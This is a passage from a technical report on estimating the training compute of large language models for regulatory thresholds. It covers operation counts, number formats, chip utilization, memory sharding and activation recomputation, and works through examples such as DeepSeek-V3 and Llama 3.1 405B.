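Developers of larger models disclose chip time more often than operations. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a version of V3 that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Training R1 itself then took about 80 hours on the same number of chips. Converting R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours into operations requires an assumption about how fast the chips ran. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% of peak speed for reinforcement learning in their main text, but 1–10% in their appendix. Across both ranges, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used between 3.6 × 10²¹ and 7.2 × 10²² FLOP,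 or roughly 0.1–2% of V3's pretraining. Knowing the number of tokens generated and trained on would allow a much narrower estimate.

That percentage varies too much between models to use as a general estimate. The main reinforcement-learning stage of CantoneseLLM v2 took 1,697 chip-hours, not counting failed attempts, compared with 327 for continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning combined. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), reinforcement learning accounts for 763 of about 53,000 recorded chip-hours.

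### Repeated data, frozen weights and sparsity

Counting a multiplication and an addition as 2 FLOP matches the way chipmakers state peak speeds. A developer that counts the pair as one operation and then divides by the advertised peak will report half its real utilization.

D includes every token each time the model trains on it. One of the Commission's examples is a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs, or passes through the data. The model processed about 10 trillion tokens, and its training took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting each token only once would give 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

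Developers sometimes freeze part of a model and train the rest. Erben and colleagues count 4 FLOP per token for each frozen weight instead of 6, because the chips still have to pass gradients back through the frozen layers but don't calculate gradients for the frozen weights. If a developer adds 1 billion trainable parameters to a frozen 70-billion-parameter model, training takes 4 × 70 billion + 6 × 1 billion, or 286 billion FLOP per token. Applying the usual formula to all 71 billion parameters would give 426 billion. Training takes even less compute if all the frozen layers come before the trainable ones, because the backward pass can stop before it reaches them.

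Fine-grained sparsity sets individual weights to zero in a regular pattern. In Nvidia's 2:4 pattern, for example, two weights in every group of four are zero, and suitable chips can skip them. Erben and colleagues count only operations on non-zero weights, which halves N for layers that use this pattern throughout training.

### Number formats

Halving the number of bits used to store each number makes calculations less precise but typically doubles the operations a chip can perform per second. Large models have usually been trained with 16-bit numbers, but shorter formats are spreading. DeepSeek used an 8-bit format for much of V3's training, and Cursor used another for the continued pretraining described in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). For V4, DeepSeek used 4-bit weights for the experts and used part of post-training to adapt the model to them.

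The Commission, Erben and colleagues, and Epoch AI all count every operation equally, whatever its number format. The best argument for this rule is that regulators use the count to estimate capability. Erben and colleagues report that, for the same number of operations, a model trained in 32-bit format performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit. If regulators gave shorter formats less weight, a developer could lower its figure by switching to a shorter one and still produce nearly the same model. Equal weighting also makes it easier to count a run that mixes formats.

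The rule's main drawback is that it weakens the link between the operation count and the resources used. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs roughly half as much chip time in 8-bit format as in 16-bit, so a fixed threshold covers cheaper runs as formats get shorter. Erben and colleagues list the link to cost among the advantages of compute thresholds. There is also less evidence about capability for the shortest formats. Their comparison stops at 16 bits, and although V3 showed that 8-bit training can produce a strong large model, it did not show that a 4-bit operation contributes as much as a 16-bit one.

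Erben and colleagues themselves depart from equal weighting when they discuss BitNet, a design with 1-bit weights that replaces most multiplications with additions. They recommend counting the operations it performs, but then suggest that the coefficient could fall from 6 to 0.16. They get this number by comparing the energy that the two kinds of arithmetic use, so it measures energy savings rather than a reduction in operations. For a model with Llama 3.1 405B's parameters and tokens, it would give 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the AI Act's threshold. Replacing each pair of one multiplication and one addition with a single addition would only halve the count, to 1.9 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. If the additions used integers, it would also be unclear whether the Act counts them, because it refers to floating-point operations, whereas California's law covers both.

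Developers sometimes weight operations by number format. DeepSeek compares the compute needed to run V4 and an earlier model in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", converting operations in other formats into their 8-bit equivalents. This is reasonable for comparing efficiency, but the result is not a raw count and should not go into a figure for the Commission.

Counting operations equally, whatever their number format, is the better rule for estimating capability with 16-bit and 8-bit training. For 4-bit training, the rule rests on an assumption that nobody has yet tested in large runs. A developer that records the operations in each format separately can follow the current rule and still recalculate its figure if regulators change the rule.

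## Counting from chips and hours

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware that did the work:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second, and utilization is the average fraction of that speed the chips achieved. The formula needs no information about the model or its data.

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of ImageGPT, an image-generating model from 2020. Its developer, OpenAI, reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s, which peak at 125 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, the peak rate and an assumed utilization of 30% gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI didn't state the number format or the utilization, so Epoch AI had to infer both. At 50% utilization, the same chip time would give 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

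### Chips and hours

If the number of chips changes during a run, the European Commission suggests applying the formula to each period separately and adding the results. For a mixture of chip types, it averages the peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type. This can give the wrong total if the types also differ in utilization. For example, if 1,000 H100s run at 40% of their peak and 1,000 A100s at 50% of theirs, multiplying the average peak by the average utilization overstates the total by 6%. It is safer to calculate each type separately.

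It isn't always obvious which chips to count. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining a language model called Beam on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. Each rack held 72 chips, but the company assigned only 64 per rack to the run. The other eight were spares that did lower-priority work until needed. Counting every chip in the racks would give 6,912, or 12.5% more.

Published hours can also cover different things within one table. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* leaves tests, discarded runs and retries out of its chip-hours, but for one long-context stage it counts all the time the team had the cluster, including startup and recovery. Applying a utilization measured during normal running to those hours would overstate the operations in that stage.

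### Model and hardware utilization

Utilization has two common definitions. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is model operations per second divided by the chips' peak speed. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) instead counts all the operations the chips execute, including those they repeat to save memory. In the invented example from the first section, run A had an MFU of 40% and an HFU of 53%. Run B repeated nothing, so its MFU and HFU were both 25%.

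Google researchers introduced MFU in their 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. They reported an MFU of 46.2% and an HFU of 57.8% for the same run. They preferred MFU for comparing systems because repeating work doesn't raise it.

To calculate MFU, a developer multiplies the tokens processed per second by the model operations per token, then divides by the chips' combined peak speed. The result depends on how the developer counts operations. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives PaLM's count per token as 6N + 12 × layers × width × text length. This count, like the one in the Apertus script, includes attention to later tokens, so its second term is twice the attention correction in the previous section.

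Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large distributed runs at 30–50%, and Erben and colleagues give a range of 20–60% for MFU. Several recent runs fall at or below the bottom of these ranges. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues examined 608 training jobs run by a research group at Nvidia and found a mean utilization of 25% (*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, 2026). *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models, shows how much utilization can vary with model size on the same four chips.

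| Training | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| *Neurograf v1*, 160 million parameters | 4 H100s | 12% |
| *Neurograf v1*, 1.5 and 3.2 billion parameters | 4 H100s | 51% |
| *Neurograf v1*, 6 billion parameters | 4 H100s | 42% |
| *EngGPT2*, pretraining | Up to 512 A100s | 21% |
| Reflection AI, pretraining | 6,144 GB300s | 21% |
| Reflection AI, mid-training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens | GB300s | 13.7% |
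| Reflection AI, mid-training on texts of up to 512,000 tokens | GB300s | 7.7% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, mean of 608 jobs | 8 to 5,888 H100s | 25% |

Part of the drop in Reflection AI's figures may come from its counting method, which leaves out the comparisons between tokens. These comparisons made up about 2% of the operations in pretraining, but they normally make up a larger share when the texts are longer.

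No run can reach 100%, because the peak is calculated for a chip that always runs at its highest clock speed. When Pedersen and colleagues had an H100 multiply large 16-bit matrices continuously, it slowed from its maximum of 1,830 megahertz to an average of 1,352 to stay within its power and temperature limits. At that speed, even an H100 that never paused would reach only 74% of its peak.

### Choosing the peak speed

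The peak speed can be calculated from the chip's design. An H100 has 132 processing units, each of which can perform 4,096 operations per clock cycle in 16-bit arithmetic. At 1.83 billion cycles per second, the chip's peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s. The peak for 8-bit arithmetic is twice as high, at 1,978 trillion.

Nvidia's product page for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, but notes that this figure assumes sparsity, meaning the chip can skip weights set to zero in the 2:4 pattern. Developers normally train language models with dense arithmetic, so the right figure is 989 trillion. Using the sparse peak with an assumed utilization would double the estimate. The sparse 16-bit peak is also almost identical to the dense 8-bit peak, so a reader can't tell from the number alone which one a developer used.

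Choosing the peak for the wrong number format can have the same effect. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports benchmarks of DeepSeek-V3 training on GB200 chips, which peak at 2,500 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. The chips achieved 857 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit and 1,048 trillion in 8-bit. Training was 22% faster in 8-bit, but utilization fell from 34% to 21% because the peak had doubled. Someone who assumed 34% utilization for the 8-bit run would overestimate its compute by 64%.

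Many training runs mix number formats. For these runs, Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak by dividing the total operations by the time the chips would need if they performed each operation at its format's peak speed. An H100 that performs 80% of its operations in 8-bit format and 20% in 16-bit has an effective peak of about 1,650 trillion FLOP/s. Averaging the two peaks in those proportions would give 1,780 trillion, which is too high because the 16-bit operations take longer.

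Using the wrong peak still gives the right speed if the utilization figure was calculated with the same peak. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, calculates MFU using the 16-bit peak, so multiplying its MFU by that peak gives the speed the chips achieved, even for an 8-bit run. Combining a utilization from one source with a peak from another can cause errors, so developers should state the two together.

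### The utilization that monitoring tools show

Nvidia's monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, reports "GPU utilization" as the percentage of recent time in which the chip was running at least one program. A chip that spends most of that time waiting for data from memory can still show 100%. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that this percentage can stay high while MFU falls.

Confusing the two could put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. If Meta had entered a monitoring reading of 98% for Llama 3.1 405B, the formula would have given 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is almost three times the usual figure and above California's threshold of 10²⁶.

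The European Commission asks for "the average percentage of GPU utilisation" without specifying which kind. For run A, MFU would give 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, HFU 4.8 × 10²², and a monitoring reading close to 100% about 9 × 10²². MFU fits the guidelines best because they let developers leave out recomputation, which HFU includes. A monitoring reading doesn't measure operations.

Pedersen and colleagues propose a better hardware measurement, overall FLOP utilization. It is the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix-multiplication units are active, multiplied by the clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. It counts nearly all executed operations, including recomputation and some padding, so it is closer to HFU than to MFU. For the 608 training jobs, it differed from the reported MFU by 6.2 percentage points on average. That is a large error for a single job when the mean MFU is 25%, but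 the average difference was below 5 points for every group of jobs with at least 768 chips.

Some of the largest differences came from mistakes in the reported MFU. For one job on 288 chips, the reported MFU was 54%, while the hardware measurement was 26%. The training software had counted operations as if the model's experts processed full-width inputs, but they received compressed ones. Correcting the operation count reduced the MFU to 18%.

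Utilization on another job was reported as 26%, but a hardware measurement gave 34%. Pedersen and colleagues considered the 26% a miscalculation because it left out recomputation, and including that raised it to 33%. By the standard definitions, though, 26% was the correct MFU and 33% was the HFU. Both numbers are useful, but a count based on the HFU would include recomputation, which the Commission doesn't require developers to count.

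### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

When a developer publishes its chip-hours and the size of its model and dataset, readers can calculate utilization by dividing the operation count by the most operations the chips could have performed in those hours.

Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which would take 78 days on 16,384 chips. At 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the hardware could have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. The usual estimate of the model's training compute, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, is 35% of that. Meta reported a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 38–43% during training.

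Attention accounts for some of the difference. The more detailed count from Erben and colleagues, 4.06 × 10²⁵ operations, raises the utilization to 37%. Counting attention as the PaLM researchers did raises it to 39%, which is within Meta's range. Interruptions probably account for some of the difference too, since the chip-hours may include time when training had stopped. How much each contributes depends on how Meta counted attention.

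DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining V3 on 2,048 H800s, or about 54 days. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market, with the same 16-bit and 8-bit peak speeds as the H100 but slower connections between chips. The operation count of 3.3 × 10²⁴ implies that each chip averaged 343 trillion FLOP/s, which is 35% of the 16-bit peak and 17% of the 8-bit peak. V3's training mixed the two formats, so its utilization against an effective peak lies between these percentages. If 80% of the operations were 8-bit, it would be 21%.

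Someone who knew only the chip-hours might reasonably assume 35% utilization. This would give the right answer with the 16-bit peak, but twice the right answer with the 8-bit peak, which is arguably the more natural choice for this model.

Speeds in FLOP/s can also mislead when sources count operations differently. Nvidia reports a higher speed for training DeepSeek-V3 on H100s than DeepSeek's own run averaged (368 trillion FLOP/s per chip, compared with 343 trillion), even though Nvidia's chips processed fewer tokens per second (1,412 each, compared with 1,543). The DeepSeek figure uses the 6ND formula, which gives 222 billion operations per token, while Nvidia's figures imply 261 billion. By Nvidia's count, DeepSeek's chips averaged 402 trillion FLOP/s, or 41% of the 16-bit peak. Tokens per second are therefore safer for comparing two runs of the same model.

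### Matching the utilization to the hours

A developer who uses the right peak and a correctly measured MFU can still get the wrong total if the MFU covers only part of the time. Reflection AI published all the figures needed to test this on its Beam model. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pretraining took 21.9 days, or 3.23 million chip-hours, on chips with a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s.

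Reflection AI measured an MFU of 21% once training had reached a steady speed. The average over all training steps was 18%, because the chips took time to get back to full speed after each restart. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that contributed to the final model. The table shows the result of multiplying each utilization by all the chip-hours.

| Utilization | What it describes | Resulting estimate (FLOP) |
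|---|---|---|
| 21% | Steady running | 5.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 18% | All training steps | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 14% | All training steps, reduced for lost time | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 13% | Utilization implied by 6ND | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

Using the steady figure overstates the compute by 64%. Allowing for slow steps and lost time removes most of the error, and rounding or the method of averaging could explain the rest. *CCL-Bench 1.0* can lead to the same problem because it calculates MFU for Google's TPU chips using only the time they spend on the operations it counts. Applying that MFU to all the hours in a run would count waiting time as working time.

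*EngGPT2* uses the hardware formula to check its model against the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. It multiplies each phase's chip-hours by that phase's utilization and adds the results, for a total of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. With 3 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens, 6ND gives 4.5 × 10²². Rounding the number of active parameters and leaving out attention would both make the 6ND figure too low. The difference doesn't affect the classification, since the higher figure is about 1/175 of the threshold.

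### The Commission's assumed 50%

The European Commission illustrates the hardware method with two anonymous models and assumes 50% utilization for both. Model H, a language model with 1 billion parameters, took 370,000 H100-hours to train. The Commission estimates its training compute at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, the highest of the Commission's eight examples.

That estimate looks too high. By the 6ND formula, a 1-billion-parameter model would have to train on 108 trillion tokens to reach it. The largest dataset among the Commission's other examples has 36 trillion tokens. If Model H trained on that many, it would have used 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and its chips would have averaged 16% utilization.

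The model's size doesn't rule out 50%, since *Neurograf v1* reports 51% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But that model ran on four chips, which would have needed more than ten years to train Model H. A run spread over hundreds of chips could have been much less efficient. The hours might also include other work, such as running a larger model that Model H learned from. In either case, it would be wrong to multiply all 370,000 hours by 50%.

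The Commission calculates that Model B, which generates images, used about 10²³ FLOP, based on 200,000 A100-hours. That is also the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, so the assumed utilization affects whether the estimate reaches it. The unrounded estimate is 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, and any utilization below 46% would put it under the threshold.

The Commission expects a developer's estimate to be accurate to within 30%. If the other inputs are correct, an estimate that assumes 50% utilization meets that standard only when actual utilization is between 35% and 65%. EngGPT2, Beam and the average job in Nvidia's sample all fall below that range. A developer therefore needs to measure utilization, or at least take it from a similar run on a similar number of chips.

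### Choosing a method

Erben and colleagues based their 20% allowance on 23 models from Epoch AI's database. The two methods' estimates for these models differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so for a model one standard deviation above the average they would differ by a factor of about 2.1. The study also claims, based on earlier research, that the methods differ by at most a factor of two, which seems slightly optimistic given this spread.

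They recommend the hardware method as the main one for regulation. It is simple and works for any training technique. For AlphaGo Zero, for example, the chip-hours would automatically include the search that produced the training examples. A developer could also report its hardware use without revealing the model's architecture or dataset size, and a cloud provider could help confirm the chip-hours.

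The paper acknowledges that chip-hours don't show how much compute each technique used if several ran on the same chips. They also miss work done on another company's hardware, such as generating training data through a paid service. If two jobs with different number formats share a chip, the paper recommends using the chip's peak speed for the shorter format, even though this may overstate the total.

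Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because a hardware estimate usually requires an assumption about utilization. Epoch AI often works from published information, whereas a regulator could ask the developer for measurements. For an outsider estimating pretraining compute, Epoch AI's argument is the stronger one, because developers often publish the number of parameters and tokens, and the utilization rates in this section range from 8% to 51%.

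For other phases, chip-hours may be the better record. A reinforcement-learning system may run several models at once and discard many of their answers. If the developer didn't log the tokens in all those answers, it can't count the operations directly, but it will probably know how long it used the chips.

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates, so that a large difference could reveal a mistake. This works only if the estimates are independent. Training software usually calculates MFU from the model's operation count, so multiplying that MFU by the peak speed and the time gives the same count again, including any errors in it. For Nvidia's 288-chip job, both methods would have given the same total, about three times too high. A hardware measurement of utilization would have exposed the problem.

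To settle whether a model has passed a threshold, Erben and colleagues would take the geometric mean of the two estimates, although their annex recommends the harmonic mean. Either average is reasonable when the difference is small and nobody can explain it, but averaging is a poor way to handle a large difference. If Model H did train on 36 trillion tokens, its two estimates would be 2.2 × 10²³ and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, with a geometric mean of 3.8 × 10²³. That mean would be 70% above the operation count only because of an assumed utilization that the developer could have checked.

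## Counting memory and the arithmetic repeated to save it

Memory often sets the minimum number of chips for a training run, but an operation count doesn't show how much memory the run needs. A memory shortage can also add arithmetic, because the chips repeat some calculations instead of storing the results.

### Bytes per parameter

Large models usually train in mixed precision, which means the chips do most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each) and keep some values as 32-bit numbers (4 bytes each). *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) itemises the training state for a model trained this way with Adam, a widely used optimizer.

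| Item | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Weights (16-bit) | 2 |
| Gradients (16-bit) | 2 |
| Precise copy of the weights (32-bit) | 4 |
| Running average of the gradients (32-bit) | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradients (32-bit) | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

The optimizer needs the precise copy because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit weight. It uses the two averages to calculate how far to move each parameter. For GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the 16-bit weights take 3 gigabytes (GB) and the full training state takes 24 GB. Hardware sized for the weights alone would therefore have an eighth of the memory needed, before counting any activations.

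The total of 16 bytes per parameter depends on the software's settings. Some programs keep an extra 32-bit copy of the gradients, which brings the total to 20 bytes by Hugging Face's count. NVIDIA counts 18 bytes because it assumes 32-bit gradients instead of 16-bit ones. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up 6.5 terabytes (TB) at 16 bytes per parameter, 7.3 TB at 18 and 8.1 TB at 20. NVIDIA also offers a setting that stores Adam's two averages in 16-bit format, which saves 4 bytes per parameter and, according to the company, has a negligible effect on training.

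Chips need memory that these totals leave out. Hugging Face allows 1–2 GB per chip for the programs that run on it. Software also sets aside temporary buffers, and free memory can end up in pieces too small to use. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw runs fail for lack of memory with more than 30% of it still free. A developer should therefore record each chip's measured peak memory alongside the calculated figure.

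### Activations

The size of the training state depends on the model, while the size of the activations also depends on the text that the chips are processing. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derived a formula for the activations of one layer in a GPT-style model:

Bytes per layer = L × b × d × (34 + 5 × a × L / d)

As before, L is the length of the text in tokens and d is the model's width. The number of texts processed at once is b, and a is the number of attention heads, the separate attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel. The 34 covers the inputs that the chips save for the layer's ordinary calculations, and the other term covers the values that attention produces for every pair of tokens. Doubling the text length doubles the memory for the ordinary calculations but quadruples the memory for the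 pairs.

NVIDIA estimates that the activations of Llama 3.1 405B take about 5,575 GB for a text of about 8,000 tokens, almost seven times as much as the 16-bit weights. The formula gives the same result for 126 layers, 128 heads and 8,192 tokens if a gigabyte means 2³⁰ bytes. NVIDIA uses decimal gigabytes for the weights and optimizer values, and in those units the activations would take 5,990 GB, so mixing the two units causes an error of about 7%.

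Values for pairs of tokens take up 90% of that memory, but most training software uses FlashAttention, which recalculates them instead of storing them. Without these values, the formula gives 575 GB.

Tensor parallelism can divide the activations among the chips that share a layer. Pipeline parallelism helps less because the first group of chips has to start several small batches before the gradients for the first one come back. With eight groups, the first group holds activations for an eighth of the layers from up to eight small batches at once, which can take as much memory as storing one small batch's activations for the whole model.

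### Copies and sharding

Without sharding, a model with N parameters and R replicas needs 16NR bytes of training state across all the chips. The replicas' activations differ because each replica processes different text.

Rajbhandari and colleagues designed the Zero Redundancy Optimizer (ZeRO) to remove the duplicated state. Each of its three stages shards more of the state among the replicas.

| | What the replicas shard | Bytes per replica | Bytes across all replicas |
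|---|---|---|---|
| No sharding | Nothing | 16N | 16NR |
| Stage 1 | Optimizer values and precise weights | 4N + 12N/R | 4NR + 12N |
| Stage 2 | The above and gradients | 2N + 14N/R | 2NR + 14N |
| Stage 3 | The above and 16-bit weights | 16N/R | 16N |

In stage 1, each replica updates only its own slice of the parameters and then sends the new weights to the others. In stage 2, each replica also discards the averaged gradients for parameters it doesn't update. In stage 3, a replica fetches the rest of each layer's weights just before using them and drops them afterwards, which adds communication.

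Developers still use these methods in 2026, often under other names. NVIDIA's training software, Megatron Core, includes a "distributed optimizer", which shards the optimizer values, and fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), which corresponds to stage 3. It also has a hybrid form in which each group of chips holds one complete copy of the state, sharded across the group. With four groups, the run holds four copies, or 64N bytes. Calculating the memory therefore requires knowing how many copies remain, as well as whether the developer used sharding.

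Some software also moves optimizer values to the server's main memory while the chips aren't using them. For DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA reports that this frees 15–20 GB per chip and adds 0.1–0.2 seconds to each training step. The run still needs the main memory that holds these values, so the developer should list it under the servers.

### A 70-billion-parameter example

Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model, in which every token uses every parameter, on 1,024 chips with 80 GB of memory each. The developer splits each replica of the model across 16 chips, using two-way tensor parallelism and eight-way pipeline parallelism, so there are 64 replicas.

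One copy of the training state takes 16 × 70 billion bytes, or 1.12 TB. The totals below assume that the chips in each replica share it equally.

| Sharding | Total training state | Per chip | Share of the chips' 81.9 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 TB | 70 GB | 87.5% |
| Optimizer values (stage 1) | 18.8 TB | 18.3 GB | 23% |
| Optimizer values and gradients (stage 2) | 9.9 TB | 9.7 GB | 12% |
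| Everything (stage 3) | 1.12 TB | 1.1 GB | 1.4% |

Stage 1 stores 64 copies of the weights and gradients, which together take 4 bytes per parameter (17.92 TB), plus one copy of the optimizer values at 12 bytes per parameter (0.84 TB). Full sharding stores the state in one sixty-fourth of the memory the unsharded run needs for it. The model operations in every row are 6 × 70 billion, or 4.2 × 10¹¹, FLOP per token.

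The developer has reserved 81.9 TB of memory in every case, so an account of the hardware should list that capacity separately from the memory the state occupies. Fourteen chips would be enough to hold the fully sharded state, but at the same speed per chip, training on them would take about 73 times as long.

### Experts and extra copies of the weights

Mixture-of-experts models need far more memory for the same number of operations, because the chips must store every expert even though each token uses only a few. NVIDIA counts 685 billion parameters in DeepSeek-V3, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The total includes 14 billion in the module that predicts an extra token. At 16 bytes per parameter, one copy of the training state takes 11 TB. A model with 37 billion parameters that used all of them for every token would need about the same number of operations but only 0.6 TB.

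NVIDIA's breakdown for training V3 on 256 chips shows what this means in practice.

| Item | Memory per chip |
|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | 36.4 GB |
| Optimizer values and precise weights | 32.1 GB |
| Activations | 131.0 GB |
| Total | 199.5 GB |

Across the 256 chips, the optimizer values and precise weights take 8.2 TB, exactly one copy at 12 bytes per parameter. The weights and gradients take 9.3 TB, more than twice the 4.1 TB needed for one copy at NVIDIA's 6 bytes per parameter. This is probably because chips holding different experts still store the same attention layers.

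The total is far more than the 80 GB on an H100, so NVIDIA describes several ways to reduce it. The weights that combine the experts' outputs can be applied earlier in the calculation, which saves 26.3 GB per chip and adds no arithmetic. Storing some activations in 8-bit format saves about 16 GB. Recalculating selected activations saves 42.4 GB.

Reinforcement learning needs more copies of the model. Chips that only generate answers need the weights but not the gradients or optimizer values, so each copy takes about 2 bytes per parameter, or 140 GB for the 70-billion-parameter model. If the developer ran 32 copies to generate answers faster, they would take 4.5 TB, four times as much as the fully sharded training state.

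Those copies also need updating as training proceeds, and NVIDIA lists exporting the new weights among the special requirements of reinforcement learning. A frozen reference model of the same size takes another 2 bytes per parameter. A critic takes another 16 bytes per parameter because it is also trained.

### Activation recomputation

In full activation recomputation, the chips save only the input to each layer during the forward pass. When the backward pass reaches a layer, they run that layer forward again from the saved input, use the recomputed activations to calculate its gradients, and then discard those activations. This second forward pass raises the executed operations from 6ND to 8ND.

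Korthikanti and colleagues found that full recomputation added 30–40% to training time. They also tested selective recomputation, which recalculates only the attention values for pairs of tokens, because these take a lot of memory to store but little arithmetic to recalculate. On one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, the combined forward and backward passes took 19.6 milliseconds without recomputation, 27.2 with full recomputation and 20.9 with selective recomputation.

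"Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models" calculates that, for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, selective recomputation saves 70% of the activation memory and adds 2.7% to the operations. The 2.7% appears too high. It equals the share of all operations used to compare tokens in both the forward and backward passes, but selective recomputation repeats only the forward part, which would add about 0.9%.

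Replacing full recomputation with the paper's methods raised MFU from 42.1% to 54.2% on a 530-billion-parameter model trained on 2,240 A100s. The improvement came from spending less of the chips' time on repeated work. The chips were hardly busier than before, because the original run's HFU, which includes the repeated forward pass, was already about 56%.

The 70-billion-parameter example shows how sharding can reduce arithmetic as well as memory. Suppose the model has 80 layers, 64 attention heads and a width of 8,192, and each replica processes texts of 4,096 tokens one at a time. The formula from Korthikanti and colleagues gives the activation memory on the chips at the start of the pipeline, which need the most:

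- No recomputation: 260 GB per chip.
- Selective recomputation: 46 GB per chip.
- Full recomputation: 5.4 GB per chip, plus space for one layer's activations at a time.

Without sharding, the training state leaves 10 GB free on each chip, so only full recomputation fits, and the chips execute 5.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Sharding the optimizer values leaves almost 62 GB free, which is enough for selective recomputation. The chips then execute about 4.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, almost a quarter less, although the model operations haven't changed.

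NVIDIA's software guide *Activation Recomputation* recommends starting with selective recomputation and using full recomputation only if the run still doesn't fit in memory. For DeepSeek-V4, engineers could mark individual sets of activations for recomputation. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that they recomputed most of the values passed between layers and all the normalized layer inputs, but avoided repeating compute-intensive operations.

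For a recent run, it is therefore better to treat 8ND as an upper limit than as the default. Assuming 8ND just because a developer used recomputation could overstate the executed operations by almost a third. If the developer fully recomputes a fraction f of the layers, the count is roughly (6 + 2f)ND, so recomputing half of them gives 7ND. The training software's settings show which kind of recomputation the developer used and for how many layers.

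### Repeated optimizer updates

DeepSeek also repeated some of V4's optimizer updates to save memory. Adam can update each parameter separately, so ZeRO can split the weights at any point. V4 used another optimizer, Muon, which needs the full gradient matrix for a set of weights at once. DeepSeek therefore assigned whole matrices to chips and padded each chip's allocation to the size of the largest allocation. The padding usually increased memory use by less than 10%.

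DeepSeek capped the number of chips that shared the work for the layers outside the experts, because spreading a limited number of grids over more chips would have wasted more memory on padding. When a run had more replicas than the cap allowed, the extra groups repeated the same update calculations. The experts contain enough separate grids to need no cap.

A Muon update takes much more arithmetic than an Adam update because it repeatedly multiplies each matrix by itself. For a 7,000 by 7,000 matrix, ten rounds take about 420,000 FLOP per parameter. If eight groups did the same update, the seven redundant updates would add about 2.9 million FLOP per parameter. The forward and backward passes take about 566 million FLOP per parameter in V4's largest batches, which have 94.4 million tokens, so the redundant updates would add about 0.5%. The share would be larger with smaller batches.

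### Whether repeated arithmetic should count

The Frontier Model Forum leaves recomputation out of training compute because it only saves memory. The European Commission says recomputation "need not be included" but doesn't forbid including it. Two developers with identical runs could therefore report figures a third apart and both appear to follow the Commission's guidelines.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Stephen Casper and his co-authors take the opposite view. They want developers to count all the compute they actually use, including operations that weren't theoretically necessary. They compare these operations to multiplications by zero, which some training methods produce in large numbers and chips still carry out.

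Casper and colleagues' concern about loopholes applies much more to distillation than to recomputation. They give no example of a developer using recomputation to hide work that made a model more capable. Full recomputation adds at most about a third to the model operations, and it only reproduces values the chips had already calculated.

Counting recomputation would also give developers a new way to manipulate the figure. A model with 8 × 10²⁴ model operations is below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, but full recomputation would raise its count to 1.07 × 10²⁵. The developer could get back under the threshold without changing the model, by sharding more of the training state or renting chips with more memory. A developer that couldn't afford those chips would face stricter rules for the same model. The Forum and the Commission's rule of excluding recomputation is therefore better for estimating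 capability.

A count of all executed operations, including recomputation, is a better guide to cost and electricity use than a count that leaves recomputation out. A developer can list recomputation separately so that readers can calculate the total with or without it.

The exclusion needs a narrow definition because training can repeat arithmetic for reasons other than saving memory. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model may process its own answers again before an update to recalculate how likely it was to produce each token. This repeats part of the work of generating the answers, but the Commission's exclusion doesn't cover it because the purpose is to provide a baseline for the update. Neither the Commission nor the Forum mentions repeated optimizer updates. The Forum's reasoning about memory would exclude DeepSeek's extra copies, which add around 0.5%, well within the 5% the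 Forum allows for approximations.

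## Accounting for communication, waiting and failures

Communication, waiting and failures mostly add time to a run, whereas recomputation adds arithmetic, so these three raise the run's chip-hours but leave its operation count almost unchanged. A developer that plans a run from 6ND has to allow for this extra time, and one that estimates operations from chip-hours has to subtract it.

### What the chips send

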